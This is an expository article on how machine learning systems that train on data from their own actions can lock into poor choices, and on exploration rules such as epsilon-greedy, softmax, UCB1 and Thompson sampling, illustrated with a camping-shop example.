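# Exploration in machine learning systems that generate their own training data

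## How a learning system comes to build its own training data

A machine learning system builds its own training data when its actions produce the records on which its next version trains. Examples include recommender systems, robots that practise a task, and language models that learn from their own answers. Control engineers, statisticians and recommender researchers have each studied this cycle under a different name, and none is standard. The term *data-building loop* covers all its forms. The system acts according to a policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. It stores the outcomes, and training on the stored data produces the next policy. An action that no policy ever tries leaves no record, so how the system explores limits what any later version can learn.

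### The loop

For example, an online shop that sells camping gear might show each visitor one recommended item and record who the visitor was, which item appeared and whether the visitor clicked. On the first day there is no log, so the staff pick the items by hand. Every night the shop retrains its recommender on the whole log, and the new version goes live in the morning. By the end of the week, most of the log comes from the recommender's own choices. If a folding kettle was never recommended, the log has no data on whether visitors would click on it.

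Write πₙ for policy n, Dₙ for the data it produces and Sₙ for the store at the end of day n. One turn of the loop is then:

- πₙ acts and produces Dₙ
- Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ∪ Dₙ
- πₙ₊₁ = Train(Sₙ)

The nearest standard term is *growing-batch reinforcement learning*. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same steps: a fixed policy gathers a whole batch, the batch joins the earlier ones, and the pooled data are used to update the policy. It warns that real deployments allow only a few cycles, so the data are much lower in quality and diversity than when a system learns continually as it acts. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the first policy trains on logs from the previous control system, which are the counterpart to the shop's hand-picked first day. For recommenders,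 *MBCAL* (2019) identifies the essential problem as guaranteeing that each new policy improves on the last, which the three lines above do not ensure.

In *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, 2021), Nathan Lambert observed that large technology companies retrain their models hours, days or weeks after new data arrive, and that a longer wait gives the current model more influence over its successor's training set. The interval can now be short even for large models. *Real-time RL for Composer* (March 2026), a post by the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a pipeline that turns users' interactions into a new version of its model every five hours. Cursor uses real users because simulating them introduces modelling errors.

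The usual guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that future cases will come from the same one. Under these assumptions, the error on the data approaches the error on new cases as the data grow. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, lists two ways for this to fail, and both apply to the shop. Its records are not independent, because Tuesday's display depended on Monday's clicks. Tomorrow's data will also come from a different distribution than today's, because a new policy will choose the items. The textbook gives the example of a network operator who predicts congestion on a link and then reroutes traffic because of the prediction, which invalidates it.

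Offline reinforcement learning, the subject of the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), lies between the two. An algorithm must learn a good policy from a fixed log of past decisions, without trying anything new. The shop solves a small offline problem each night, but the policy it learns then generates part of the next day's log.

### The vocabulary, with the shop as example

Formally, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, so it can be random. For example, it might show first-time visitors the tent 90% of the time and the stove 10%. The *reward* is the number the system is designed to maximize, here 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

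If a display has no effect on later visits, the shop faces a *bandit* problem, in which it repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. It learns whether the visitor clicked on the tent, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on the stove. If displays do affect later visits, the shop needs to model the problem as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of situations (*states*), a set of actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to the next. For example, a customer who has just bought a tent is in a new state, and a sleeping bag is now the better item to show.

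The *greedy* action is the one that looks best on the data so far. *Exploration* is behaviour that yields data the system would not get by always acting greedily, such as showing the kettle to a few visitors while the tent leads. *Regret* is the reward lost by not acting optimally from the start. If the best item draws 10 clicks per 100 displays and the shop keeps showing one that draws 7, the shop's expected regret after 1,000 visits is 30 clicks.

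*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that more data would remove. One click in 10 displays and 1,000 clicks in 10,000 both give an estimate of 10%, but only the first estimate is likely to change much with more displays. In both cases, whether the next visitor will click remains uncertain because of noise, which more data would not remove.

### Coverage

Coverage is how well the collected data represent the situations and actions that another policy would meet. The standard measure is a ratio. For a policy of interest π, let d(s, a) be the frequency with which π would meet situation s and take action a there, and let μ(s, a) be the frequency of the same pair in the data. Then

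C(π) = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all situations s and actions a.

Researchers call this ratio the *concentrability coefficient*, and *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it in this form for any policy. Most theorems use the ratio only for the best policy, as Rashidinejad and colleagues first did in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). Earlier work required a bound for every policy at once, which is a much stronger condition on the data.

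Suppose half the shop's visitors are new and half are returning, and the policy of interest shows every new visitor the tent and every returning visitor the stove. Each of these pairs then makes up 50% of the policy's displays. In the log, new visitors shown the tent make up 1% of the records, and returning visitors shown the stove make up 40%. Dividing the policy's frequency by the log's gives 50 for the first pair and 1.25 for the second, so the coverage ratio is 50, the larger of the two. A log of 10,000 displays has about 100 records of new visitors shown the tent, but it would have 5,000 if this policy had chosen the displays.

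The ratio C is never below 1, because both sets of frequencies add up to 100%. Pairs that neither the policy nor the data contain count as zero. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a bandit with a fixed log, a suitably cautious rule comes within ε of the best action's reward using a number of records proportional to C/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. A ratio of 50 therefore calls for about 50 times as much data as a ratio of 1.

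Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true average rewards are 1 and 0. All but one of the records in the log concern the better action, so its coverage is nearly perfect. A rule that picks the highest observed average still loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however long the log, because the single record of the worse action may happen to show a high reward. A cautious rule guards against this by subtracting a penalty from the estimate of any action with few records. A shop that learns from its own recommendations can also correct the error by showing the overrated item the next day and seeing that nobody clicks, which an offline learner cannot do.

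An infinite ratio means that the policy of interest does something that never appears in the data. If that policy is the best one, then according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data. This limit concerns guarantees and treats each pair of situation and action as a separate entry in a table. A recommender that has seen many clicks on saucepans may still guess correctly about the kettle, but its guess rests on an assumption about how alike the two are, which the log has no data to test.

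*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an offline learner's coverage as "inherited, not constructed". In a loop, the system constructs its own coverage, and does so unevenly. Ignoring sampling noise, each day's log has a ratio of exactly 1 for the policy that produced it. If the shop pools 100 equal days and its visitors stay the same, the ratio is at most 100 for any policy that ran on one of those days, because that policy produced at least a hundredth of the data. The ratio can be infinite only for policies that never ran. The shop cannot simply compute the ratio that matters most, because its definition refers to the best policy, which the shop is trying to find.

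### Selecting what is seen and changing what is there

When a system generates its own training data, its policy selects what the system observes and may also change what there is to observe. These two effects are easy to confuse.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, separate the two with a block diagram of automated decision-making, in which a decision can feed back into any of five components. In the loop they call the ML model feedback loop, decisions only select which data get recorded. A hiring algorithm gets data on the skills of the people the firm hired, a lending algorithm gets repayment records only from people who received loans, and predictive policing records crime where the police patrol. A rejected loan applicant also has some ability to repay, but it goes unrecorded. Retraining alone does not create such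 a loop. A weather service that refits its model every night observes the next day's weather regardless of its forecast.

The other four kinds of feedback alter the people, their measured features, the outcomes or the pool of people who turn up. Lending decisions can both hide outcomes and change them. If a lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. If it grants the loan at a higher interest rate because the model predicts default, the higher rate makes default more likely. The record added to the training data is accurate, but the outcome it records partly reflects the lender's own decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) keeps these categories and notes that several can operate in one system.

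The remedy depends on whether the policy only selects which data are recorded or also changes its users. If it only selects, a modest number of randomly chosen displays or loans supplies the missing data. If it also changes users, the random displays change them too, and older records may no longer describe current customers. A Markov decision process can model some of these changes if the state records them (for example, that the customer now owns a tent) and the rules for moving between states stay the same.

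### Dual control and the general argument

The idea that an action can both get a result and gather information comes from control theory. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced *dual control*, the problem of steering a system whose characteristics are not fully known. *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) described a controller that combines "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive actions that bring the system to the required state.

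Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through about the simplest case there is. A system sits at distance x from its target, and the controller applies a push u. The next position is ax + bu plus noise of variance Q. The controller knows a but has only an estimate of b, with mean μ and variance σ². One common approach, *certainty equivalence*, treats μ as if it were exact. Such a controller does learn, but passively, from whatever its pushes happen to reveal. A more careful one minimises the expected cost of the next step, which gives

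u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²),

where U is the price of effort. The less the controller knows about b, the larger σ² is and the weaker the push. But the push is also the experiment. After it, the variance of the estimate becomes σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q). With σ² = 4 and Q = 1, a push of 1 cuts the variance to 0.8, a push of 0.1 leaves it at about 3.85, and no push leaves it at 4. A sufficiently unsure controller hardly acts, so it stays unsure, which control theorists call the *turn-off phenomenon*.

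A dual controller avoids this problem by planning at least two steps ahead, so that it chooses the first push partly for how much a better estimate will help at the second step. In Klenske and Hennig's example, the best first push is then away from zero. Such planning is hard to compute. The expected cost has no closed form even with two steps, and *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) still describes exact dual control as tractable only for relatively small problems. Many exploration rules in machine learning need less computation because they favour uncertain actions without calculating how useful the resulting knowledge will be.

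Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette extended Feldbaum's point about a controller and its machine to all learning systems in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022). They argue that supervised learning takes its dataset as given, though any such dataset is incomplete and goes out of date. Reinforcement learning does explore, but usually inside a prebuilt simulator, so exploration changes which of the simulator's possible experiences the system meets, and how often, without adding new ones. Their running example is a virtual assistant that finds good deals on Amazon, collects ever more data about Amazon and ends up visiting no other shop. In the 2023 journal version, they propose an outer loop that seeks new data where the model is weak and, nested within it, an inner loop that trains on that data.

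The paper presents an argument and reports no experiments. Part of its thesis is a matter of definition. If every choice of what data to collect counts as exploration, including web crawling, then every learning system depends on exploration. The more substantial claim is that the model's current weaknesses should guide data collection, because a deployed model that only retrains on its own interactions tends to reinforce its existing biases.

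### What it would take to characterise exploration

If an engineer could characterise a loop's exploration, they could predict its course from its design before running it. For the shop, the design consists of the training rule, the rule for choosing items, the retraining interval and how long the store keeps old records. The engineer would want to predict which visitors and items the log will cover, how many nights that will take, where the recommendations will settle and, if they settle badly, how they will be wrong.

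Theory answers parts of this for small, well-behaved cases. Chen and colleagues, whose monograph deals mostly with finite tables of situations and actions, write that sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings, which exclude a neural network that recommends from a catalogue of a million products. Regret, the most familiar measure, also doesn't measure coverage. A shop with very low regret rarely shows its weak items, so it holds few records about them. If the owner later cares about returns instead of clicks, a log that was excellent for increasing clicks may be nearly useless for studying returns.

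## Why a system that never explores can stay wrong

A system with a greedy policy, which always takes the action it currently estimates to be best, is the easiest to analyse. It still learns, because every action adds a record to its training data, but it can settle permanently on a worse action.

### Lock-in with two actions

Suppose the camping shop sends each parcel with one of two couriers. Courier A delivers on time 90% of the time and courier B 50%, but the shop doesn't know this. It tries each courier once, then always uses the one with the better average. There is a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance that A's trial parcel is late and B's is on time. A's average is then 0. B's average will probably drift down towards 50%, but it can never reach 0, because one of B's parcels arrived on time. The shop therefore never uses A again.

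A shop stuck with B loses 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on-time deliveries per parcel. The probability of getting stuck is 0.05, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per parcel. Over 10,000 parcels, the expected loss is 200 deliveries, though about one shop in twenty loses some 4,000 and most of the others lose almost nothing. The expected loss per parcel doesn't shrink with time, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Researchers call this *linear regret* and treat it as failure. They aim for *sublinear regret*, where the average loss per round goes to zero.

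The shop can also get stuck in other ways. In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) prove a rule for where a greedy learner ends up. The rule uses an endless list of each courier's results, with a running average computed after every entry. Apart from ties, the shop settles on the courier whose running average has the higher minimum, because it drops a courier only when that average falls below the other's. If both trial parcels are late, both minimums are 0 and the shop settles on the first courier to deliver on time. This is B 36% of the time, which adds 1.8 percentage points to the 5%. Including the rare cases in which both couriers start well, the chance of ending up with B is about 7%, and the long-run expected loss is just under 0.03 per parcel.

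A longer trial helps this shop. With three parcels each, the chance that all of A's are late and all of B's are on time is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. But no fixed length is enough for every problem. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed-length trial schedule followed by greedy choice, there is a problem on which regret grows linearly.

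A system may stay wrong even if its individual users explore. On a review platform, each customer picks what looks best from earlier customers' reports, so together the customers act as a greedy learner. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models customers who each make several choices in a row, and so have a reason to experiment early and use the result later. In the paper's main model, with two options and a small penalty for each choice, the customers as a group still abandon the better option with positive probability, for any fixed number of choices per customer. This happens because each customer explores only if they expect to benefit within their own visit, and after enough bad reports about the better option, they no longer expect to benefit from trying it.

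A small chance of lock-in can still be worth accepting if the system will only run for a short time. Over 100 parcels, the courier shop's expected loss is just under three deliveries, the same as if it deliberately sent about seven parcels with B. Zhou and colleagues study a greedy rule that credits every action with some imaginary successes at the start, so that it takes more bad results to drop one. As this credit grows, the chance of lock-in falls exponentially, but the rule loses more by trying weak actions. With well-chosen credits, the rule matched or beat leading exploration algorithms in simulations over fixed horizons, although its regret still grows linearly in the very long run.

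### Overrated and underrated actions

A greedy loop corrects overestimates much better than underestimates. An overrated courier keeps getting parcels, so new deliveries correct its average, but an underrated one gets none, so its average doesn't change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that with two actions, the learner updates only the higher estimate, so the lower one can never rise. It also proves that a greedy learner eventually stops switching between actions, after which an underrated action stays underrated.

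Organisation researchers call this the *hot stove effect*, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. In *Adaptation as information restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that repeating whatever has worked can make people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change, behaviour usually attributed to their attitudes.

Suppose one product always earns a shop £5 per display, and another earns £10 or nothing with equal probability. Their true averages are equal, but a greedy shop that tries both and then shows whichever has the higher average so far will end up showing only the safe one. The risky product's running average is certain to fall below £5 at some point. The shop then stops displaying it, so its average never recovers, while the safe product's average stays at £5. If the risky product instead earns £10 with probability 0.6, it is better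 by £1 per display on average, but the greedy shop still settles on the safe one with probability 2/3. An observer might conclude that the shop is averse to risk, although its rule only compares averages.

The same asymmetry biases the averages in the log. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that when earlier results influence what gets sampled next, under natural conditions the sample averages are too low in expectation. For example, suppose two couriers each have a true on-time rate of 50%. The shop tries each once and gives a third parcel to the one that did better, choosing at random if they tie. After all three parcels, each courier's expected average is 43.75%. This happens because the third parcel is more likely to go to a courier that started well, which tends to pull its average back toward 50%, so a courier that started badly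 is more likely to keep its low average.

Nie and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial that tests promising treatments on more patients. The observed averages then underestimate the effect of every treatment. In a data-building loop, someone who reads the log as if it were a random sample would likewise think the neglected actions are worse than they are. Nie and colleagues also propose a statistical correction that reduced the bias and the estimation error in their experiments.

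### Decoys

The shop learns nothing about courier B from a delivery by courier A. But in many problems, the result of one action gives information about others. For example, sales at one price help predict sales at a nearby price. In such problems, a greedy learner might discover its mistake without ever trying the better action.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this happens. Let f*(a) be the true average reward of action a, and let F be the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible, which includes f*. In each round, the greedy learner finds the function in F with the smallest squared error on the data so far, and takes the action that is best under that function. The main theorem assumes that F and the set of actions are finite, that each function has a single best action, and that the rewards have Gaussian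 noise. It relies on two definitions:

- A suboptimal action a is *self-identifiable* if it is also suboptimal under every function f in F with f(a) = f*(a). In other words, knowing the action's exact reward is enough to rule it out. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal actions are.
- A *decoy* is a function in F that has the wrong best action but is right about that action's reward. If a* is the truly best action and a′ is the decoy's, then f_decoy(a′) = f*(a′) < f*(a*).

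A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If knowing a suboptimal action's reward doesn't rule it out as optimal, then some function in F gives that action its true reward and makes it optimal, and this function is a decoy. Conversely, if a decoy exists, then knowing the reward of the suboptimal action it makes optimal doesn't rule that action out.

The true on-time rates for couriers A and B are (0.9, 0.5). If the shop has no prior knowledge, (0.2, 0.5) is a decoy, because it makes B look like the better choice and correctly predicts that half of B's parcels will be on time. If the shop knew that the two rates add up to 1.4, there would be no decoy, because enough deliveries by B would show that B's rate is 0.5 and A's must therefore be 0.9.

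In the theorem, K is the number of actions, T₀ is the number of initial trials, and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference, on any action, between f* and another function in F.

- If there is no decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds is at most T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t), whatever the initial data.
- If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each action, then with some probability p > 0 it takes the decoy's action in every later round. This probability is at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ is now measured from the decoy instead of from f*.

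In the second case, expected regret grows by at least p × (f*(a*) − f*(a′)) per round, which has the same form as 0.05 × 0.4 in the courier example.

To prove the first half, Slivkins and colleagues suppose that the learner has taken a suboptimal action many times. The action's average observed reward is then within Γ/2 of its true reward with high probability. Any function that assigns this action the wrong reward fits the data worse than f* does, so the function the learner chooses must assign it the right one. By self-identifiability, the action isn't the best one under that function, so the learner doesn't take it again.

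The proof of the second half relies on two chance events. First, in the initial trials, every action other than the decoy's gives a result close to what the decoy predicts. Second, after the initial trials, the average result for the decoy's own action stays close to its true value forever. If both events occur, the decoy always fits best and the learner always follows it. The events are independent because they concern different actions, and each has a positive probability, so the probability that both occur is also positive.

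Slivkins and colleagues show that in a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm has sublinear regret if it avoids actions that the data have already shown to be suboptimal. Greedy learning therefore succeeds only on problems that are easy in this sense, and its success owes little to greedy choice itself.

Decoys are also common. Slivkins and colleagues find them for almost all problems in several standard families, including those where the reward is a linear function of the action's features. Suppose a product page can include a video (v) and a size guide (g), each coded as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the true profit is 0.8v + 0.3g. The best page has both and earns 1.1. Now suppose the system wrongly believes that profit is 0.25v − 0.25g. Under this belief, the best page has the video but not the guide, and its predicted profit is 0.5. Its true profit is also 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3). The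 belief is wrong about the value of both features, and even about whether the guide helps, but data from this page alone can't correct it because the profit matches the prediction.

The theorem extends to *contextual bandits*, in which the learner sees the situation before it acts. A decoy must be right about the reward of its recommended action in every situation. The theorem also extends to *episodic reinforcement learning*, in which the system moves through a series of states and then starts again. The learner picks the model that makes its whole history most probable. A decoy must predict the correct distribution of everything the system observes under the decoy's policy, including the sequence of states, so richer observations make it harder for a wrong model to be a decoy. For this version, Slivkins and colleagues need more initial data for each policy, and they assume that no two models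 differ too much in the probability they give to any outcome.

These results prove that lock-in can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. With 10 actions and Γ = 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000, so the guaranteed minimum probability of failure is e raised to minus some multiple of 1,000. The true probability could be far higher, or so small that no real system would ever fail this way. The guarantee of success can also be weak, since (K/Γ)² is 10,000 in the same example.

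The exact division into success and failure also holds only for finite classes. For infinite classes, Slivkins and colleagues have a partial result with a margin ε. Greedy learning succeeds if knowing a suboptimal action's reward to within ε is enough to rule that action out, and it fails if F contains a decoy and every function within ε of it. Some problems meet neither condition. The theory also assumes that the learner finds the best-fitting function exactly and that F contains the truth. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a neural network trained on a shop's log. Slivkins and colleagues list approximate greedy learning as an open problem.

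### When varied situations do the exploring

Greedy learning can work well when situations vary enough. If the shop's model predicts that hikers prefer the stove and families prefer the tent, a greedy policy will show both items because both kinds of customer visit. The shop gets data on each item without ever showing customers the one its model predicts they will like less.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, made this precise. They describe each customer by a vector x of features, and each action i has an unknown vector βᵢ such that its average reward is x·βᵢ. Their condition, *covariate diversity*, requires a constant λ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

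the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ · 1{x·u ≥ 0}] is at least λ.

The indicator 1{x·u ≥ 0} keeps only the customers on one side of a flat cut through the origin. The condition requires that, for every such cut, the customers on each side still vary in every direction. A greedy policy with two actions makes such a cut, because it picks action 1 when x·(β̂₁ − β̂₂) is positive, where β̂ᵢ is the current estimate of βᵢ. However wrong the estimates are, each action then gets a fixed minimum share of the customers, who vary enough for the estimates to converge. Bastani and colleagues also assume that not too many customers are close to indifferent between the two actions, and prove that regret grows only as log T over T rounds, the best possible rate.

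Many practical models fail this condition because they include a constant term, a feature equal to 1 for everyone, so that an action can be better or worse for all customers alike. If u is −1 on that feature and 0 on the rest, nobody is on the positive side of the cut. The courier shop is an extreme case because a constant is its only feature. The guarantee also covers only two actions. With three or more, an underrated action may not look best for any customer, and Bastani and colleagues prove only that greedy learning succeeds with some probability.

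Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, asked how much variety greedy learning needs. They were motivated by decisions such as loans and bail, where experimenting on one person to benefit later ones may be unfair. In their model, an adversary chooses the features of every action, and a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is then added. If all actions share one parameter vector with d entries, greedy learning needs no initial data, and its regret over T rounds is at most about √(Td)/σ². Every record improves the estimate for all the actions, so a bad early estimate doesn't cut off the data that would correct it. If each action has its own vector, the learner needs some initial examples of each. The number needed doesn't depend on T, but with too few examples, regret in some simple cases grows linearly with T with constant probability.

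*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) gives a stronger result for linear problems with similar noise. The greedy algorithm's regret, averaged over the learner's prior, matches that of any other algorithm up to factors polynomial in log T.

However, variety is enough only with a suitable model. Slivkins and colleagues show that linear contextual problems have no decoys if the features of each action are varied enough. But almost all problems have decoys if the model assumes only that similar customers and items have similar rewards. A linear model can use clicks on a tent to estimate coefficients that also apply to a kettle, whereas a similarity-only model learns little about items unlike those it has shown.

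The largest empirical comparison gives greedy learning a better record than the worst-case theory would suggest. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, took over 500 classification datasets and turned each into a contextual bandit. The algorithm saw an example, chose a label and learned only whether that label was right. They compared the greedy method with four that explore:

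- RegCB picks the action that would be best under an optimistic estimate.
- Cover-NU randomises among a deliberately varied set of policies.
- Greedy bagging trains several policies on random resamples of the data.
- ε-greedy picks an action at random in a small share of rounds.

The table gives the number of datasets on which the greedy method was significantly better minus the number on which it was significantly worse. "Fixed" means all settings except the learning rate were the same for every dataset (330 datasets). "Tuned" means the best settings were used for each dataset (530 datasets). Bietti and colleagues coded the losses in two ways, either as −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

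| Greedy against | Fixed, −1/0 | Fixed, 0/1 | Tuned, −1/0 | Tuned, 0/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −64 | −30 | −124 |
| Cover-NU | +10 | −17 | −93 | −150 |
| Greedy bagging | +50 | +36 | −22 | −75 |
| ε-greedy | +54 | +52 | +58 | +5 |

In the first column, the greedy method is a close second to RegCB. In the last column, it clearly loses to three of the four. Changing the coding only adds a constant to every loss, so it doesn't affect which answer is best, but it greatly changes how the greedy method compares. Tuning favours methods with more settings to tune, and the greedy method has few. A live system also can't rerun its history under every setting, so the columns with fixed settings are closer to practice.

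About three quarters of the datasets have only two labels, the case Bastani and colleagues' theorem covers. This doesn't seem to explain the result, because on the 36 held-out datasets with at least ten labels, the greedy method was still about level with RegCB (+1) and Cover-NU (−4). But the greedy method failed badly on some datasets where Cover-NU did not. The datasets were also stationary, so an algorithm's choices never affected which examples came next.

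Bietti and colleagues also tested whether the logs could be used to evaluate a different policy, one that picks labels at random. The greedy method's logs gave poor estimates, and ε-greedy's logs gave much better ones.

### The bootstrap problem

In all these models, an action's average reward in a given situation doesn't depend on how often the system takes it. When practice raises the reward instead, a system can get stuck even if its estimates are accurate and it has no bad luck. The shopping assistant in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, for example, ends up visiting only Amazon. It trains in a simulation of the web and refines that simulation with the pages it visits. Each visit to Amazon improves the simulation of Amazon, so the assistant gets better at using the site and earns higher rewards there.

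Suppose the assistant currently saves its user 10% on Amazon and 8% at a smaller shop, but would save 15% at the smaller shop if it had as much practice there as on Amazon. Even though both estimates are correct, a greedy assistant will choose Amazon every time. A few random visits to the smaller shop would only confirm the 8%. To discover the 15%, the assistant would have to accept worse deals there until it had enough practice.

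The paper calls this the *bootstrap problem* and describes the end state as a fixed point, where retraining on the data it produces leaves the assistant unchanged. However, the paper says standard exploration methods may be enough to escape when the set of possible experiences is limited.

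## Rules that make a system explore

To escape lock-in, a system has to keep trying actions that look worse than the current best. The simplest rules choose some actions at random. Others direct trials towards actions the system has little data on, which wastes fewer trials but requires an estimate of the system's uncertainty.

### Random noise

An *ε-greedy* system takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all the actions. The rule requires no knowledge of the problem. Suppose the camping shop applies it to courier A (on time 90% of the time) and courier B (50%), with ε = 0.1. Even when the shop's estimates are right, B gets 5% of the parcels, which lowers on-time deliveries by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 per parcel for as long as the shop runs. The greedy shop's expected loss was just under 0.03, so ε-greedy is only slightly better on average, but no shop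 settles on B permanently.

Lowering ε over time makes regret sublinear. With ε = t^(−1/3) in round t, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), according to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a faster schedule, with ε proportional to K/(d²t), where K is the number of actions. Regret then grows only as log T, but d must be smaller than the gap between the best action and the second best, and that gap is unknown at the start.

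*Softmax* or *Boltzmann* exploration makes bad-looking actions rarer than mediocre ones. If Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, the system picks a with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ),

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, B gets 27% of the parcels at τ = 0.4 and 1.8% at τ = 0.1.

The formula uses the estimates but not the number of records behind them, so a courier with one late parcel out of one gets the same share as a courier with a thousand late out of a thousand. This makes it hard to choose how fast to lower the temperature. If τ = 1/(2 ln t) and the estimates differ by g, the odds of choosing the worse-looking action are t^(−2g). When g is above 1/2, these odds have a finite sum over infinitely many rounds, so the system may never try that action again. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) cites a two-action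 problem in which any temperature below this schedule leads to linear regret.

Slower cooling has its own cost. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) considers a schedule that guarantees every action a probability of at least 1/t, and notes that its regret can still be almost linear. Softmax is nevertheless common in reinforcement learning, where theory has been slow to catch up with it. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) gives what it describes as the first bound on how much data the classical softmax version of Q-learning needs. (Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state.)

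An *entropy bonus* builds the randomness into the objective. The system looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s).

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. If the estimates are fixed and there are finitely many actions, the best policy is exactly softmax with temperature α, so it also doesn't depend on how much data each estimate is based on. Entropy can also collapse during training despite the bonus, which is a common problem in language models.

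### Optimism

Random noise keeps spending trials on actions that the data have already shown to be poor. An optimistic rule instead scores each action by the highest average that the data make plausible, then takes the action with the highest score. The best-known version is UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". In the form given by *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the score in round t is

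average(a) + √(2 ln t / n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of times the system has tried action a.

Suppose A's trial parcel is late and B's is on time, the same unlucky start that left the greedy version stuck on B. UCB1 might then continue as follows.

| Parcel | A's average (tries) | A's score | B's average (tries) | B's score | Sent with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (1) | 1.48 | 1 (1) | 2.48 | B | on time |
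| 4 | 0 (1) | 1.67 | 1 (2) | 2.18 | B | late |
| 5 | 0 (1) | 1.79 | 0.67 (3) | 1.70 | A | on time |
| 6 | 0.5 (2) | 1.84 | 0.67 (3) | 1.76 | A | on time |

A greedy shop would have sent parcels 5 and 6 with B. Under UCB1, A's score rises while the shop isn't using it, because ln t grows and n(A) stays the same. B's bonus shrinks each time the shop uses B. After six parcels, each courier has delivered two out of three on time, so A no longer has a lower average because of its bad start.

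This rule limits how often the shop chooses B. With high probability, each courier's true rate lies within its bonus of the observed average. B can then have the higher score only if twice its bonus is at least 0.4, the true gap between the couriers' rates. Solving for n(B) shows that B gets at most 8 ln t / 0.4² parcels, apart from the rare rounds in which a true rate falls outside that range. That is about 460 of the first 10,000 parcels and 690 of the first million. Over a million parcels, the shop loses at most about 280 on-time deliveries, whereas the greedy shop's expected loss is nearly 30,000.

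UCB1 works without knowledge of the gap, but it requires rewards within a known range and a count for every action. A neural network that predicts clicks for a million products has no useful count for each situation and no confidence interval that anyone has proved correct. Applying optimism to such a network requires a substitute for √(1/n), and most of the difficulties below come from the substitutes.

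### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, replaces the upper bound with a random draw. The system keeps a probability distribution over each action's true average, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. Its probability of choosing an action therefore equals the probability, given the data, that the action is best.

A standard choice for the couriers is to treat all on-time rates as equally likely at first. After the unlucky start, the distribution for A has density 2(1 − x) at rate x, and the distribution for B has density 2x. A's draw is higher than B's with probability 1/6, in which case the next parcel goes with A. If the shop had a thousand late parcels from A and a thousand on-time ones from B, that probability would be practically zero.

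According to *Exploration and Persuasion*, the regret of Thompson sampling grows as log t with the best possible constant. The rule needs a prior distribution and a way to sample from the updated distribution. Both are easy with two couriers, but with a neural network the sampling is only approximate. A common approximation trains an *ensemble* of several networks with different random starting points or resampled data and picks one network at random. If all the networks agree on a wrong answer, the system behaves like a greedy one.

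### Exploring over many steps

A bandit learner finds out about an action by taking it once. When a reward comes only after a long sequence of actions, the learner has to coordinate its exploration across those actions. Suppose a task requires 20 correct moves in a row, with two options for each move. Random moves succeed about once in a million attempts (1/2²⁰). Until the first success, the data contain no reward to learn from.

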